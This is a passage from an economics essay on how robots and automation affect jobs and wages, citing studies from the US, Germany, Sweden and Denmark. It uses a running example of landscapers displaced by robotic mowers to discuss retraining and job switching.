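The industries that bought robots might have been in trouble for other reasons, such as Chinese imports. Using European data doesn't solve this if the same problem hit those industries in Europe too. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledged this risk and checked for it. Across industries, robot adoption was not closely related to import competition, offshoring or investment in computers. The exposed areas had no unusual trends in jobs or pay from 1970 to 1990, before most of the robots arrived, and the results did not depend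 on carmaking. These checks make it fairly likely that robots caused the local losses.

Graetz and Michaels got more favorable results from the same source of robot data. They compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced employment of low-skilled workers. Both results can be right, because a factory with robots may pay its remaining workers more while the people it no longer employs compete for other jobs in the area and lower pay there. A comparison of industries leaves out most of that effect on local pay.

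German evidence is a better reason to doubt that the American numbers apply elsewhere. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs in Germany between 1994 and 2014, but growth in business services offset the loss, so total employment in the exposed areas did not fall. German employers and unions often agree to retrain workers within the firm, which may explain part of the difference. The number of jobs a robot eliminates seems to depend heavily on the labour market around it.

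### Machines that barely save money

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots displace workers from some tasks but also make products cheaper, which creates demand for workers in other tasks. This demand is greater when robots save more money.

In the mowing example, the crew charged $55 for a two-hour job. If the crew refuses a pay cut and a robot does the job for $54, two hours of paid work disappear and the customer has $1 to spend on something else. If the robot costs $15, the same two hours disappear, but the customer has $40 to spend, which would pay someone for two hours at $20 an hour. A robot that is only slightly cheaper than the crew is therefore the worst kind for workers in general, although the crew loses the job either way.

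Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that replace workers but bring society little gain. Their standard example is the supermarket self-checkout, which saves the shop a cashier's wages but leaves the customer to do the scanning (Dizikes 2020, *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*). A robotic mower is somewhat similar if its owner has to edge the lawn and free the mower when it gets stuck in flower beds.

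Whether displaced workers find other work also depends on how quickly employers create new kinds of jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate, as Dizikes reports, that in industries that automated, machines displaced 17 per cent of jobs from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks created 19 per cent. From 1987 to 2016, machines displaced 16 per cent and new tasks created only 10 per cent.

If the figures are totals for each period, displacement by machines rose from about 0.43 per cent of jobs a year before 1987 to 0.55 per cent after, while new work fell from about 0.48 to 0.34 per cent. The displacement total would be slightly lower for the second period because that period is 11 years shorter. Both changes hurt workers. The new tasks also went increasingly to skilled workers, so a former assembler had fewer of them to move into.

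### How much wage inequality comes from automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the change in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and whether they were born in the United States. To estimate how much of each group's work machines had taken over, they took the fall in labour's share of each industry's income that was due to automation and assigned it mostly to the groups that did routine work there.

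Acemoglu and colleagues extended this work by adding a measure of new tasks. The table shows their estimates for 1980 to 2016, with each change measured relative to other groups.

| Change in a group's work | Hourly pay | Hours worked per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation removes 10 per cent of its tasks | −12% | −8.2% |
| New tasks add 10 per cent | +8.5% | +26% |

Automation and new tasks together account for 67 to 84 per cent of the differences in pay growth between groups. The theory that technology simply makes skilled people more productive explains at most a few percentage points.

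The headline figures measure pay differences between groups, so they leave out inequality within a group, such as white American-born men aged 30 with a high school diploma. The figures are also relative, so they would not change if automation made every group 10 per cent richer. A group that lost 12 per cent relative to the rest might still be better off than in 1980, although many less-educated men were not.

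Critics can also question the use of a falling labour share to measure automation, since an industry's labour share can also fall when a few companies come to dominate it and raise their prices. Acemoglu and colleagues included measures of these price increases, the growth of different industries and their productivity, and found that each played a more limited role. This reasonably answers the objection, but it doesn't rule out that groups who did routine factory work also lost pay for another reason, such as the decline of the unions many of them belonged to.

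The simple estimates also ignore what Acemoglu and Restrepo call ripple effects. In the model in their 2017 paper, *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, workers who lose one kind of task compete for others, so automation can lower the pay of people whose own jobs are not automated, though the displaced workers still lose the most. Automating higher-paid work can also have this effect. If software displaces accountants and some of them take office jobs that require less education, the people who would otherwise get those jobs may end up in lower-paid ones.

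### How low pay protects a job from machines

Computers did not replace cleaners and gardeners, and the usual explanation is that their work was too hard to program. Acemoglu and Loebbing add that even where a machine could do the work, these workers' wages were so low that replacing them wasn't profitable.

Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and a machine could do an hour of the clerk's work for $20, while a cleaner earns $12 and a machine could do an hour of cleaning for $18. An employer would buy only the clerk's machine, even though the cleaning machine is cheaper, because only the clerk's machine costs less than the worker's wage. If all machines then become 40 per cent cheaper, an hour of machine cleaning costs $10.80, which is less than the cleaner's wage, so the cleaner could be replaced too.

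In the model, tasks run from simple to complex, and more skilled workers are relatively better at the complex ones. A machine can do some tasks better than others. The least-skilled workers keep the simplest task as long as

w/a < c/m

where w is their hourly wage, a is how much of the task they do in an hour, c is the hourly cost of a machine and m is how much the machine does in an hour. Rearranged, this says that w must stay below c × a/m, which is the break-even wage again. A low w protects the workers, and so does a machine that is slow at the task.

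While machines are too expensive to do the simplest tasks, they take over tasks of middling complexity. As they get cheaper, they take over both simpler and more complex tasks, pushing some people into simpler work and others into more complex work. Pay polarises because the workers nearest to the automated tasks lose the most relative to everyone else. But if machines become cheap enough to do the simplest tasks too, each further fall in their cost pushes everyone towards more complex work, and the least-skilled workers do worst.

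The reversal happens only if machines, compared with the least-skilled workers, are better at the simplest tasks than at the most complex ones. If robots stay clumsy for long enough, automation may never reach the simplest tasks.

### Evidence for the low-pay explanation

Low-paid jobs are usually also hard to automate, so wage data alone can't separate the effect of low pay from that of technical difficulty. A better test is a case where pay or the supply of workers changes while the technology stays the same. Acemoglu and Loebbing point to the end of the bracero programme, after which growers switched to machines that were already on sale. Higher minimum wages also led factories to adopt more robots. Both cases show that low pay can delay automation where a suitable machine exists. They don't show that low pay was the main reason cleaners kept their jobs after 1980, because no machine could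 have cleaned an office.

To estimate the size of these effects, Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to American wages in 1980 and to estimates of how automation had changed them by 2016, when equipment and software cost 79 per cent less. In those estimates, automation hurt workers around the 30th percentile most (those paid more than 30 per cent of workers). Relative to their pay, automation raised pay by about 2 per cent at the 10th percentile, 3 per cent at the median and 21 per cent at the 90th. Polarisation was therefore lopsided, with the lowest-paid workers gaining slightly on those just above them but falling far behind those at the top.

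They then used the model to calculate what several further changes would do:

- Another 79 per cent fall in machine costs would reach further down the wage scale and increase inequality more than the first fall did. Pay at the bottom would still rise, because machines would also get better at work they already do. Without that benefit, it would fall considerably.
- Raising the minimum wage from $10.35 to $16.10 would increase pay by up to 10 per cent at the bottom and lower it by up to 5 per cent at the top. Total employment would fall by about 10 per cent, with all the losses at the bottom.
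- Removing a tenth of the lowest-paid fifth of workers, and fewer from the next fifth, would raise low pay by about 3 per cent, even though employers would automate more.

The last result resembles what happened to farm wages after 1964, when a much larger loss of workers produced no measurable rise. It suggests that deporting landscapers would do little to raise the pay of those who remain.

The model's job losses from a minimum wage are less believable. The model assumes that employers compete so hard for workers that everyone already earns the value of what they produce, so any higher wage must eliminate jobs. If employers can pay less than that value, a minimum wage can raise pay without the same job losses.

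Acemoglu and Loebbing also simulate advances in AI and find that these would harm low-paid workers more than cheaper machines in general would. This finding depends on their assumption that machines improve most at tasks they could not do before, at both ends of the scale, and they note that AI may mostly affect office work. The result is therefore more useful for understanding robots that learn manual work than for predicting the effects of chatbots.

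The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a harsher prediction in 1950, comparing automatic machines to slaves and writing that any labour competing with them "must accept the economic consequences of slave labor". Acemoglu and Loebbing show that his prediction holds in their model only for workers whose strengths and weaknesses closely match the machine's. Someone who can do only what a robotic mower does would lose real pay, but a gardener with other skills might not, and could end up better off because goods become cheaper.

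### Low pay since 2020

After the pandemic, low-paid workers in the United States got their largest raises in decades. Dube, in *Inflation inequality meets wage compression*, gives the growth in hourly pay after inflation between 2019 and 2024:

| Position in the pay range | Real change, 2019–2024 |
| --- | --- |
| 10th percentile | About +15% |
| Median | About +6% |
| 90th percentile | About +7% |

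Pay at the 10th percentile rose more than it had over the previous 40 years combined. The ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th, a common measure of inequality, fell by about 7 per cent.

Autor, Dube and McGrew (2024), in *The Unexpected Compression*, calculate that this undid about a quarter of the increase in that inequality over the previous four decades. The estimate was nearly 40 per cent in the November 2023 version of the paper and about a third in the abstract of another version. In all three versions, the change was large but left most of the earlier increase in place.

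The researchers attribute the growth in low pay to competition for workers. Employers had many vacancies, and young people without a college education became much more likely to leave for better pay. Those who changed employers got most of the raises. Low pay also grew faster in states where workers were scarcer, which is hard to explain by a change that affected the whole country equally, such as a new technology.

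This fits the idea that low-paid workers had been earning less than customers were willing to pay for their work. A restaurant can underpay a cook in this way if the cook has no better job to go to. Once other restaurants start hiring, the cook has better options, and pay rises towards what customers are willing to pay, even if the machines in the kitchen stay the same. Minimum wages also rose in many states, and Aboobaker and Skott (2025) argue in *The recent compression of US wage inequality* that conditions in goods markets can affect the spread of wages too.

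Dube found that the lowest-paid workers still had most of their relative gains in November 2025, and that the gains looked larger after adjusting for workers' age, sex and education. The gains therefore didn't arise merely because low-paid people dropped out of work and raised the average. But real pay at the 10th percentile hardly grew during 2025, and Dube expects these workers to be the most vulnerable if unemployment rises. In May 2026, Bruenig warned in *The strange rush to declare the end of inequality* against treating inequality as solved, since at least two-thirds of its earlier rise remains.

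### The end of polarisation

In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured how much the mix of American occupations changed in each period since 1880. They found that it changed less from 1990 to 2017, despite the internet, than in any earlier period. Deming told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that the pace had picked up again from about 2019.

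Deming, Ong and Summers, quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Changing US Labor Market* (2024), say that polarisation was strong between 2000 and 2010, much weaker from 2010 to 2016, and has since stopped. The best-paid occupations are still growing, but the lowest-paid no longer are. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), they report that growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled and that retail sales jobs fell by 25 per cent in a decade.

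They think online shopping probably explains the loss of retail jobs. If so, shop assistants are losing jobs for much the same reason as bank tellers, because fewer customers come in.

Rising pay and stagnant employment fit the third row of the supply-and-demand table, in which workers find better alternatives. Between 1980 and 2005, by contrast, demand for services seems to have raised pay even as displaced workers moved into service jobs. Customers' taste for services probably lasts longer than a shortage of workers, which ends when unemployment rises.

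Rising wages may also have led employers to start automating low-paid work. In the earlier example, a machine cleaned for $18 an hour and a cleaner earned $12, so the machine's cost had to fall by 33 per cent before anyone would buy it. If the cleaner's pay rises by 15 per cent to $13.80, a fall of 23 per cent is enough. Nobody has shown that higher wages caused the stall in service jobs, and the pandemic changed customers' habits at the same time. But if Acemoglu and Loebbing are right, low pay helped protect these workers from automation, and the raises they won after 2020 have weakened that protection.

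### What the record can tell landscapers

Autor and Dorn counted gardeners as service workers, so landscaping was among the jobs that displaced office and factory workers moved into. Service pay rose modestly from 1980 to 2005, which shows that a large inflow of workers need not lower pay if customers also want more services.

It is weak evidence about the effects of a robot that mows. A landscaper whose main task a machine takes over is in the position of the clerk in 1980, not the gardener. The more relevant finding is that groups who lost 10 per cent of their tasks ended up with 12 per cent lower relative pay. It can't be applied directly to landscapers, because it covers broad groups of similar workers rather than single occupations. Suppose landscapers make up 4 per cent of young immigrant men without a high school diploma, and robots take over half of the landscapers' tasks. The group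 would lose 2 per cent of its tasks, so its relative pay would fall by about 2.4 per cent. Builders' labourers and kitchen workers would share the loss, because former landscapers would compete with them for jobs.

Spreading the loss this way helps landscapers and hurts the other workers. It also makes the effect hard to find in landscapers' wages, because comparing their pay with that of similar workers would show only the part of the loss that had not yet spread.

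Low pay probably explains the slow adoption of robots better in lawn care than in most service work, because robotic mowers were already on sale in the 1990s, when nobody could buy a robot to clean an office. American households mostly kept hiring people or mowed their own lawns. Cheap labour, large gardens and the poor performance of early robots are all plausible reasons. Robots are now cheaper and the lowest-paid landscapers earn more, and both changes give customers more reason to replace these workers with robots.

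A clerk or machinist who lost a job in the 1980s could usually find low-paid service work, because the number of those jobs was growing. Landscapers already do low-paid service work, and the number of those jobs has stopped growing. If robots displace them, they will have to compete for a fixed number of similar jobs or qualify for the better-paid occupations that are still expanding.

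## Which displaced workers reach better-paid jobs

Average pay in an occupation doesn't show what happens to people who leave it, so economists have followed individual workers in the United States, Sweden and Denmark for ten years or more. Smaller studies have followed taxi drivers and telephone operators.

### Moving up or down from routine work

Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has interviewed the same American families since 1968, to follow people in routine jobs such as clerical and assembly work. Their ability, meaning the lasting qualities that make one person earn more than another in the same job, strongly influenced which jobs they moved into. In the 2011 draft of the paper, which covers 1976 to 2007, the more able tended to move up into professional and managerial jobs, and the less able down into manual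 jobs such as cleaning.

An invented example shows why workers leave an occupation for both less skilled and more skilled jobs. Suppose a worker with skill s can earn 12 + 0.5s dollars an hour as a cleaner, 8 + s as a clerk or 1.6s − 4 as a manager. Skill raises pay least in cleaning and most in management. Then a machine lowers every clerk's pay by $2 an hour.

| Skill | Clerk's pay before | Clerk's pay after | Best other job | Result |
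| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $18 | $16 | Cleaner, $17.00 | Moves down, loses $1.00 |
| 14 | $22 | $20 | Cleaner, $19.00 | Stays, loses $2.00 |
| 18 | $26 | $24 | Manager, $24.80 | Moves up, loses $1.20 |

All three are worse off, including the one who becomes a manager. The clerk in the middle loses the most because neither of the other jobs suits them well enough to be worth taking.

The American data broadly fit this pattern. The pay premium for routine jobs fell significantly, and Cortes found that people who left these jobs had faster pay growth in the long run than people who stayed. Those who moved to lower-skilled work had slower pay growth than the stayers for up to two years. But Cortes (2019) reports in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs* that men who stayed in routine jobs eventually fell behind even those who had moved to lower-skilled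 manual work.

This doesn't mean the stayers should have left, because people choose whether to move. A machinist who would make a poor security guard has good reason to stay in the factory. Having pay that grows faster than the stayers' pay is also a low standard, as the example shows.

Comparisons of pay also leave out people without jobs. *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, finds that routine employment fell most among certain groups, mainly men with little education and women with intermediate education. These groups also account for a substantial part of the growth in low-paid manual work and in the number of people without a job. In the paper's model, though, automation alone explains only a fairly small part of these changes.

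### Twenty-eight years in a shrinking occupation

Sweden's records cover the whole population, so researchers can add up what people earned over most of a career. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) followed people from 1985, when they were employed and aged 25 to 36, until 2013. It compared those whose occupations later shrank with similar people whose occupations did not.

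The study of Swedish workers counted an occupation as shrinking if its US employment fell by more than 25 per cent between 1984 and 2016, based on old and new editions of an American government careers guide. The American guide suits this purpose because its categories are much finer than the later Swedish ones. For example, it separates typists, whose numbers collapsed, from secretaries, whose numbers grew. About 13 per cent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later shrank, including typists, switchboard operators and machine fitters.

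People in those occupations might have earned less anyway. Military entrance tests suggest that men in them had somewhat weaker cognitive and social skills than other men. But the difference almost disappears between men of the same age, education, county and earnings in 1985, so the comparison seems fair.

The table gives losses relative to similar workers over the 28 years.

| Worker | Loss of employment | Loss of earnings |
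| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 1–2%, or two to six months | 2–5% |
| Lowest-paid third of the occupation | 5.5–6.5%, or 1.2 to 1.4 years | 8–11% |

Comparing people in similar occupations and industries gives smaller estimates of average losses. This comparison is fairer, but the occupations compared also differed less in how they fared, so it may understate the losses from a severe decline in an occupation.

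An average loss of 2 to 5 per cent is small for people whose occupation was disappearing, and it is measured relative to other Swedes, whose pay was rising. The median wage grew by about 1.8 per cent a year after inflation, or roughly 65 per cent over 28 years, so a typical worker in a shrinking occupation still ended up much better off than in 1985.

The lowest-paid third of workers, ranked against others in the same occupation, lost 8 to 11 per cent, which comes to between two and three years' pay. Edin and colleagues also found large losses among people whose earnings were low compared with the whole workforce. Many landscapers would be in both groups.

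In Sweden, workers at the bottom had larger losses, the opposite of what the simplest theory of job choice predicts. The researchers use the example of typists who can become cashiers. The worst typist gives up little by changing jobs, but the best typist gives up a real advantage and is unlikely to be equally good as a cashier, so the best typists should lose most.

The likely reason is that changing jobs takes time, and takes longer for people employers are less keen to hire. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the employment lost in shrinking occupations, and time spent retraining for just under a tenth. The lowest-paid workers were also more likely to leave their occupation than those in the middle of the pay range, and the best-paid may have been too. The best-paid probably left for good offers, while many of the lowest-paid left because they had lost their jobs.

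That difference may also explain why the Swedish results are less favourable to leaving than the American ones. Edin and colleagues found no sign that people who stayed in shrinking occupations did significantly worse than people who left. If some people leave by choice and others are forced out, the average outcome for leavers can easily be close to that for stayers.

Sweden also spends heavily on helping unemployed people find work, which may have kept losses down. The researchers' estimates for the United States are similarly modest, but much less precise. Even in Sweden, losses were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and the late 2000s, so workers' losses from robots probably depend a great deal on whether other employers are hiring at the time.

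### When new jobs require new skills

Most of the Swedish occupations shrank slowly, and employers could often cut jobs by hiring fewer people. Workers who are laid off suddenly tend to lose more in earnings. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45 per cent of the fall in American workers' earnings after a layoff to technological change.

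Braxton and Taska measured technological change by using online job advertisements to compare how often employers in each occupation asked for computer and software skills in 2007 and 2017. They then matched this to a survey of people who had lost jobs through no fault of their own. According to their summary of the study, people from the occupations with the fastest-growing software requirements lost the most pay, and this was because of the losses among those who had to change occupation.

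Suppose a drafter is laid off after 20 years, and every new drafting job requires software the drafter never learned. The drafter might take a lower-paid job at a building supplier, where knowing how to read plans is still useful. Without the layoff, the drafter might have learned the software gradually at work, so the layoff and the new technology do more harm together than either would alone.

Occupations that came to require more software may have differed in other ways, such as being in struggling industries, so the 45 per cent figure is less certain than it sounds. It also doesn't apply well to mowing, because employers say almost anyone can learn to run a robotic mower. A laid-off landscaper would still qualify for most new landscaping jobs, but there would be fewer of them. Skill requirements would matter more if the remaining jobs involved repairing robots or diagnosing plant disease.

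### How refugees moved Danish workers into better jobs

In Denmark, the arrival of refugees willing to do manual work seems to have raised the pay of the Danes who had been doing it. Foged and Peri (2015), in *Immigrants' Effect on Native Workers*, studied how Danish workers without a college education fared when refugees settled near them.

Immigrants usually go where there are jobs, which makes their effect on pay hard to isolate. But from 1986 to 1998 the Danish Refugee Council decided where refugees would live. It knew their nationality and family size but not their skills, and it placed them wherever public housing was available. Over 90 per cent accepted their placement. This created small clusters of Somalis, Iraqis and others in towns they had not chosen. When wars drove many more people out of the same countries after 1994, the newcomers tended to join those clusters.

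Foged and Peri could therefore predict each town's share of refugees without using any information about its economy:

predicted share = sum over countries (share of the country's refugees placed in the town × people from that country in Denmark) / town's working-age population in 1988

Suppose the Council placed 2 per cent of Somali refugees in a town of 20,000 working-age people. If the number of working-age Somalis in Denmark rises from 2,000 to 10,000, the predicted number in the town rises from 40 to 200, or from 0.2 to 1 per cent of its working-age population.

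The refugees mostly took jobs as cleaners, labourers, drivers and machine operators. To see whether Danes left such work, the researchers scored every occupation for complexity:

complexity = ln((communication + cognitive tasks) / manual tasks)

A job that scores 0.2 for communication, 0.2 for cognitive tasks and 0.8 for manual ones has a complexity of −0.69. One that scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 has a complexity of 0.29.

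The table shows the effect on less-educated Danes when refugees' share of local employment rose by 1 percentage point. The first column tracks each person only while they stay at the same workplace, and the second tracks them through all their jobs.

| Outcome | Same workplace | All jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity of the work | No clear change | +1.3% |
| Manual content of the work | No clear change | −0.9% |
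| Hourly pay | +1.6% | +1.8% |

So Danes moved to less manual work mainly by changing employers. Those who stayed with their employers also got raises, probably because they already did tasks, such as supervising or dealing with customers, that the refugees' work made more valuable.

Foged and Peri also compared people by where they lived in 1994, even if they later moved. Hourly pay for people from the quarter of municipalities most exposed to the later inflow ended up about 2.4 per cent higher than for people from the least exposed quarter, and the gap was still there in 2008. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1995.

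The gains went to people who could change jobs easily. Danes aged 21 to 36 in 1994, and those fairly new to their workplace, moved into more complex jobs and earned more. Those aged 37 to 51 barely changed occupation and got essentially no raise. More than ten years later, those in the exposed areas seemed to work slightly less, perhaps because some retired early.

The higher hourly pay didn't clearly raise less-educated Danes' total earnings. The estimated effect over the 14 years to 2008 is positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The inflow of refugees was also small. Between 1994 and 2008, their share of employment rose only about 1 percentage point more in the most exposed municipalities than in the least exposed. The Danish case is good evidence that cheap competition can push people into better jobs, but it doesn't show that they would adapt to a much larger or faster change.

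### How far a robot resembles an immigrant

Robotic mowers and newly arrived refugees both add to the supply of manual work, and existing workers do better if they can move to tasks that the mowers or refugees do badly. But several differences make robots harder to compete with than refugees.

Immigrants spend money where they live. A refugee who earns $30,000 a year and spends $20,000 of it locally helps to pay the wages of shop assistants, bus drivers and hairdressers. A robot doesn't add this spending, and what customers save by using one makes up for the difference only if it is much cheaper than a crew.

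Immigrants need a wage they can live on and can leave for better jobs, while the price of a robot can keep falling, well below what any person would accept. Factories can also build as many robots as customers will buy, whereas the number of refugees in Denmark depended on wars and the government.

The Danes' main advantage was that they spoke Danish. Most of the refugees did not, so they competed less for jobs that involved talking to customers and colleagues. Robots are also poor at such work, but many American landscapers are immigrants with limited English. In that respect they resemble the refugees more than the Danes who moved into better-paid jobs.

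Borjas and Freeman compared competition from robots with competition from immigrants in *From Immigrants to Robots* (2019). Using robot shipments to American industries, mostly in manufacturing, they estimated that one more robot reduced employment and pay in an industry by about as much as two or three additional workers would, and by far more than one additional immigrant would. The result is plausible because an industrial robot can work around the clock and do several people's work. It probably exaggerates the threat from a small household mower that replaces a few hours of work a month, but it fits rather well for a robotaxi that does the work of two drivers.

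### What retraining changes

If young Danes gained because they could change occupation, training might help others do the same. The main US federal programme for this comes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examines about 23 million records of people who took part between 2017 and 2023.

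About 95 per cent of participants received no training, only lighter help such as job matching and career advice. Among those whose jobs before and after this help were known, 27 per cent returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry.

Jacobs and Canedy scored each person's outcome from −1 to 1. Half of the score was based on the change in pay and half on the change in how routine the person's work was, because computers had been taking over routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Pay often improved, but people's work usually didn't become less routine.

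People who received training did better, and over three-quarters of them earned more in real terms afterwards than before. But only 39 per cent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, and only 29 per cent to work with fewer routine manual tasks.

Training probably raised pay by less than the measured gains, because people often enroll after their earnings have dropped. Someone who normally earns $600 a week might have had their hours cut until they earned only $300, then enrolled, then found a normal job again. Their pay doubled, but it would have recovered without the course. The study could also score only people who had earnings afterwards, so it leaves out those who finished training and found no work. The records often lack information on occupations too. In a random tenth of the data, only 22,972 people, or about one record in a hundred, had everything needed for the score.

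The largest group of people who trained, about 16 per cent, became heavy-truck drivers. Others became registered nurses, practical nurses or medical assistants. Before training, many had worked in food service or in "administrative and support services", a category that includes landscaping firms, cleaning companies and temporary-work agencies.

A landscaper who retrains as a trucker may have to retrain again because of self-driving trucks, a risk the study's measure of routine work doesn't capture.

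Apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while they learn, had the best results but made up only about 2 per cent of training in 2023–24. Jacobs and Canedy found that apprentices still did better than similar participants. However, employers choose their apprentices and administrative records don't measure motivation, so part of the difference may reflect who was chosen.

Randomised trials deal with that problem. Programmes that train people for a specific industry, such as health care or information technology, have accepted applicants by lottery, so researchers could compare those who got a place with those who didn't. Katz, Roth and colleagues reviewed these trials in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Earnings rose by about a tenth to a third, and in some programmes the gains lasted for years. The gains came mostly from getting people into better-paid industries and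 occupations rather than from getting more of them into work.

These results are much better than those from earlier trials of general training, but the programmes screen applicants for basic skills and motivation before the lottery. In some programmes, only about one applicant in five passes. The lottery makes the gain credible for people who pass the screening, but it doesn't show what the same course would do for someone who reads English poorly or can't attend full-time.

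The courses also cost several thousand dollars per person, and the longest cost far more. The federal programme spends about $500 million a year on vouchers for around 200,000 people, or about $2,500 each. Still, a $6,000 course that raised a $30,000 income by 12 per cent would add $3,600 a year and pay for itself in 20 months. Funding more places seems worthwhile, but the trials can't show whether some graduates took jobs that other applicants would have got. That matters more if thousands of displaced people train for the same occupation at once.

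### A landscaper's next job

The table compares hourly pay in some jobs that a landscaper might move to. The figures for pest control workers and janitors are annual pay in May 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025) divided by 2,080 hours, and the table compares them with the $18.50 an hour that grounds maintenance workers earned then. The figures for sprayers and tree workers are for 2025, when landscapers earned $18.82 an hour.

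| Next job | Median hourly pay | Compared with landscaping | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Janitor | $17.30 | −7% | No formal education |
| Pest control worker | $21.50 | +16% | High school diploma |
| Pesticide sprayer | $22.28 | +18% | Licence in most states |
| Crew supervisor | About $24 | About +30% | Experience, dealing with customers |
| Tree worker | $24.50 | +30% | Heights, chainsaws, training on the job |
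| Electrician | About $30 | About +60% | Diploma, apprenticeship of four or five years, licence in most states |

The supervisor's figure is a rough estimate that assumes supervisors still earn about 40 per cent more than janitors, as they did on average in Autor and Thompson's data for 1980 and 2018. Irrigation technicians aren't in the table because the official statistics count sprinkler installers as landscaping workers. The best-paid quarter of landscapers earn more than $22.52 an hour, and skilled irrigation technicians are probably among them.

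Irrigation and tree work are the most natural next steps for someone already on a crew, because the worker can learn them on the job and the employer may need that work done anyway. Becoming an electrician pays much better but takes years. An apprentice who starts at $15 an hour and gets a $3 raise each year would reach $30 after five years. Compared with someone who stays in landscaping at $18.82, the apprentice would have earned almost $10,000 less in total after two years and would catch up during the fourth.

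If a landscaper has already lost the job and the alternative is warehouse work at $14 an hour, the apprenticeship at $15 pays more from the first day. Losing the job therefore makes retraining a better investment, but also harder to afford, because a family used to $18.82 an hour has to live on $15. Someone with no savings may have to take the first job available, even if the apprenticeship would eventually pay far more.

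Employers can't lawfully hire displaced workers who lack permission to work, and federal training programmes don't accept them. A landscaper on an H-2B visa can work only for the employer who applied for it, so can't simply become an apprentice electrician. Limited English makes it harder to pass a licence exam or explain a quotation to a customer. Many landscapers also lack the high school diploma that pest control firms and apprenticeships usually ask for.

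Age makes each of these moves harder. The Danes over 36 gained almost nothing, Jacobs and Canedy found worse results for older participants, and among the telephone operators, the older women most often stopped working. A 55-year-old landscaper with a bad back is unlikely to take up work that involves climbing trees, and a firm may hesitate to spend five years training someone who could retire soon afterwards.

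Even workers who face none of these obstacles may not find a better-paid job, because there are few openings. Grounds maintenance has only about 110,000 jobs outside landscaping, such as tree work and spraying. If one in eight of these jobs opens up each year, as in grounds maintenance generally, there are about 14,000 openings. Robots that displaced a tenth of landscapers would put 119,000 people out of work, more than eight for every opening. There are more openings for electricians, around 80,000 a year, but displaced landscapers would have to compete for them with young people leaving school.

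The Bureau expects far more openings in building cleaning and grounds maintenance, about 788,700 a year combined. Most are in cleaning, which requires no diploma or licence. A displaced landscaper could probably find a cleaning job quickly, but it would pay about 7 per cent less than landscaping.

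## What happens if robots reach many manual jobs at once

Cleaning is the easiest job for displaced landscapers to move into, but only if robots don't take over that work too. A robot that could weed and prune would have to move through untidy places and handle unfamiliar objects. Cleaning, kitchen work and warehouse work require much the same abilities, so engineers who solved these problems for one job would be a long way towards solving them for the others. The dial telephone replaced telephone operators but didn't affect typing or restaurant work, so it may be a poor guide to what such robots would do.

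### Why a similar job may be no refuge

In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) estimated how much harder it is for workers to move to other jobs when machines threaten similar jobs at the same time. Fan measured how much cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill 306 US occupations require, using about 200 characteristics from the Labor Department's O*NET database. Fan then used ChatGPT to classify which tasks in each occupation conventional machines and software could do without human help. The occupations most open to this kind of automation had similar skill requirements, high for manual skill and low for cognitive skill.

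People move most readily between occupations that require similar skills. Fan measured how readily they move by comparing changes in pay and employment as automation spread between 1980 and 2000. The table gives the resulting reallocation elasticities, which are the percentage changes in relative employment for each 1 per cent change in relative pay.

| Moves | Reallocation elasticity |
| --- | --- |
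| Among mainly cognitive jobs | 4.8 |
| Among mainly interpersonal jobs | 4.4 |
| Among mainly manual jobs | 2.1 |
| Between one kind of skill and another | 1.1 |
| Between any two jobs, if all moves were equally easy | 3.1 |

Manual skills are often specific to one trade or machine. A good welder may be a poor roofer, while a good data analyst could probably work in several kinds of office.

A simplified economy with two manual and two cognitive occupations of equal size shows why it matters which jobs a machine reaches. Write e for how strongly employers' demand for an occupation responds to its pay, and κ for the reallocation elasticity. The share of a fall in demand that shows up as lower relative pay is

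pass-through = e/(e + κ)

Fan sets e at 1.34. Suppose demand falls so far that pay would drop by 20 per cent if nobody could change jobs. If the machine affects one manual job but not the other, κ is 2.1 and the pass-through is 39 per cent, so pay drops by about 8 per cent relative to the other manual job. If the machine affects both, workers can move only into cognitive work. κ is then 1.1 and the pass-through is 55 per cent, so manual pay drops by about 11 per cent relative to cognitive pay.

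Real occupations mix skills, so Fan's estimates of the pass-through for them range from 20 to 50 per cent. For production workers, it is 40 to 45 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if all moves were equally easy. Changing occupation also makes up for less of the loss. Workers whose relative pay fell by about a third recovered on average only 20 per cent of that loss by switching occupations, which left them about 27 per cent worse off.

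The contrast between manual and cognitive jobs is less certain than the table suggests, because the margins of error for the two overlap. Fan's model also leaves out people who lose a job and don't find another, and it assumes that a talent for a job makes the work easier without raising output. When Fan assumed instead that talent raises output, the pass-through for the occupations most open to automation rose to between 60 and 65 per cent.

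### When machines spread faster than people can move

Past automation was slow enough for many people to adjust. Fan estimates that shifts in employment absorbed about two-thirds of the fall in demand for the exposed occupations from 1985 to 2019, and lower relative pay absorbed the rest.

Fan then considered what would happen if AI affected office work on the same scale as those decades of automation, but by 2030. The scenario relies on how slowly people respond to pay. When an occupation's relative pay rises by 10 per cent, the relative flow of people into it grows by only about 0.7 per cent that year.

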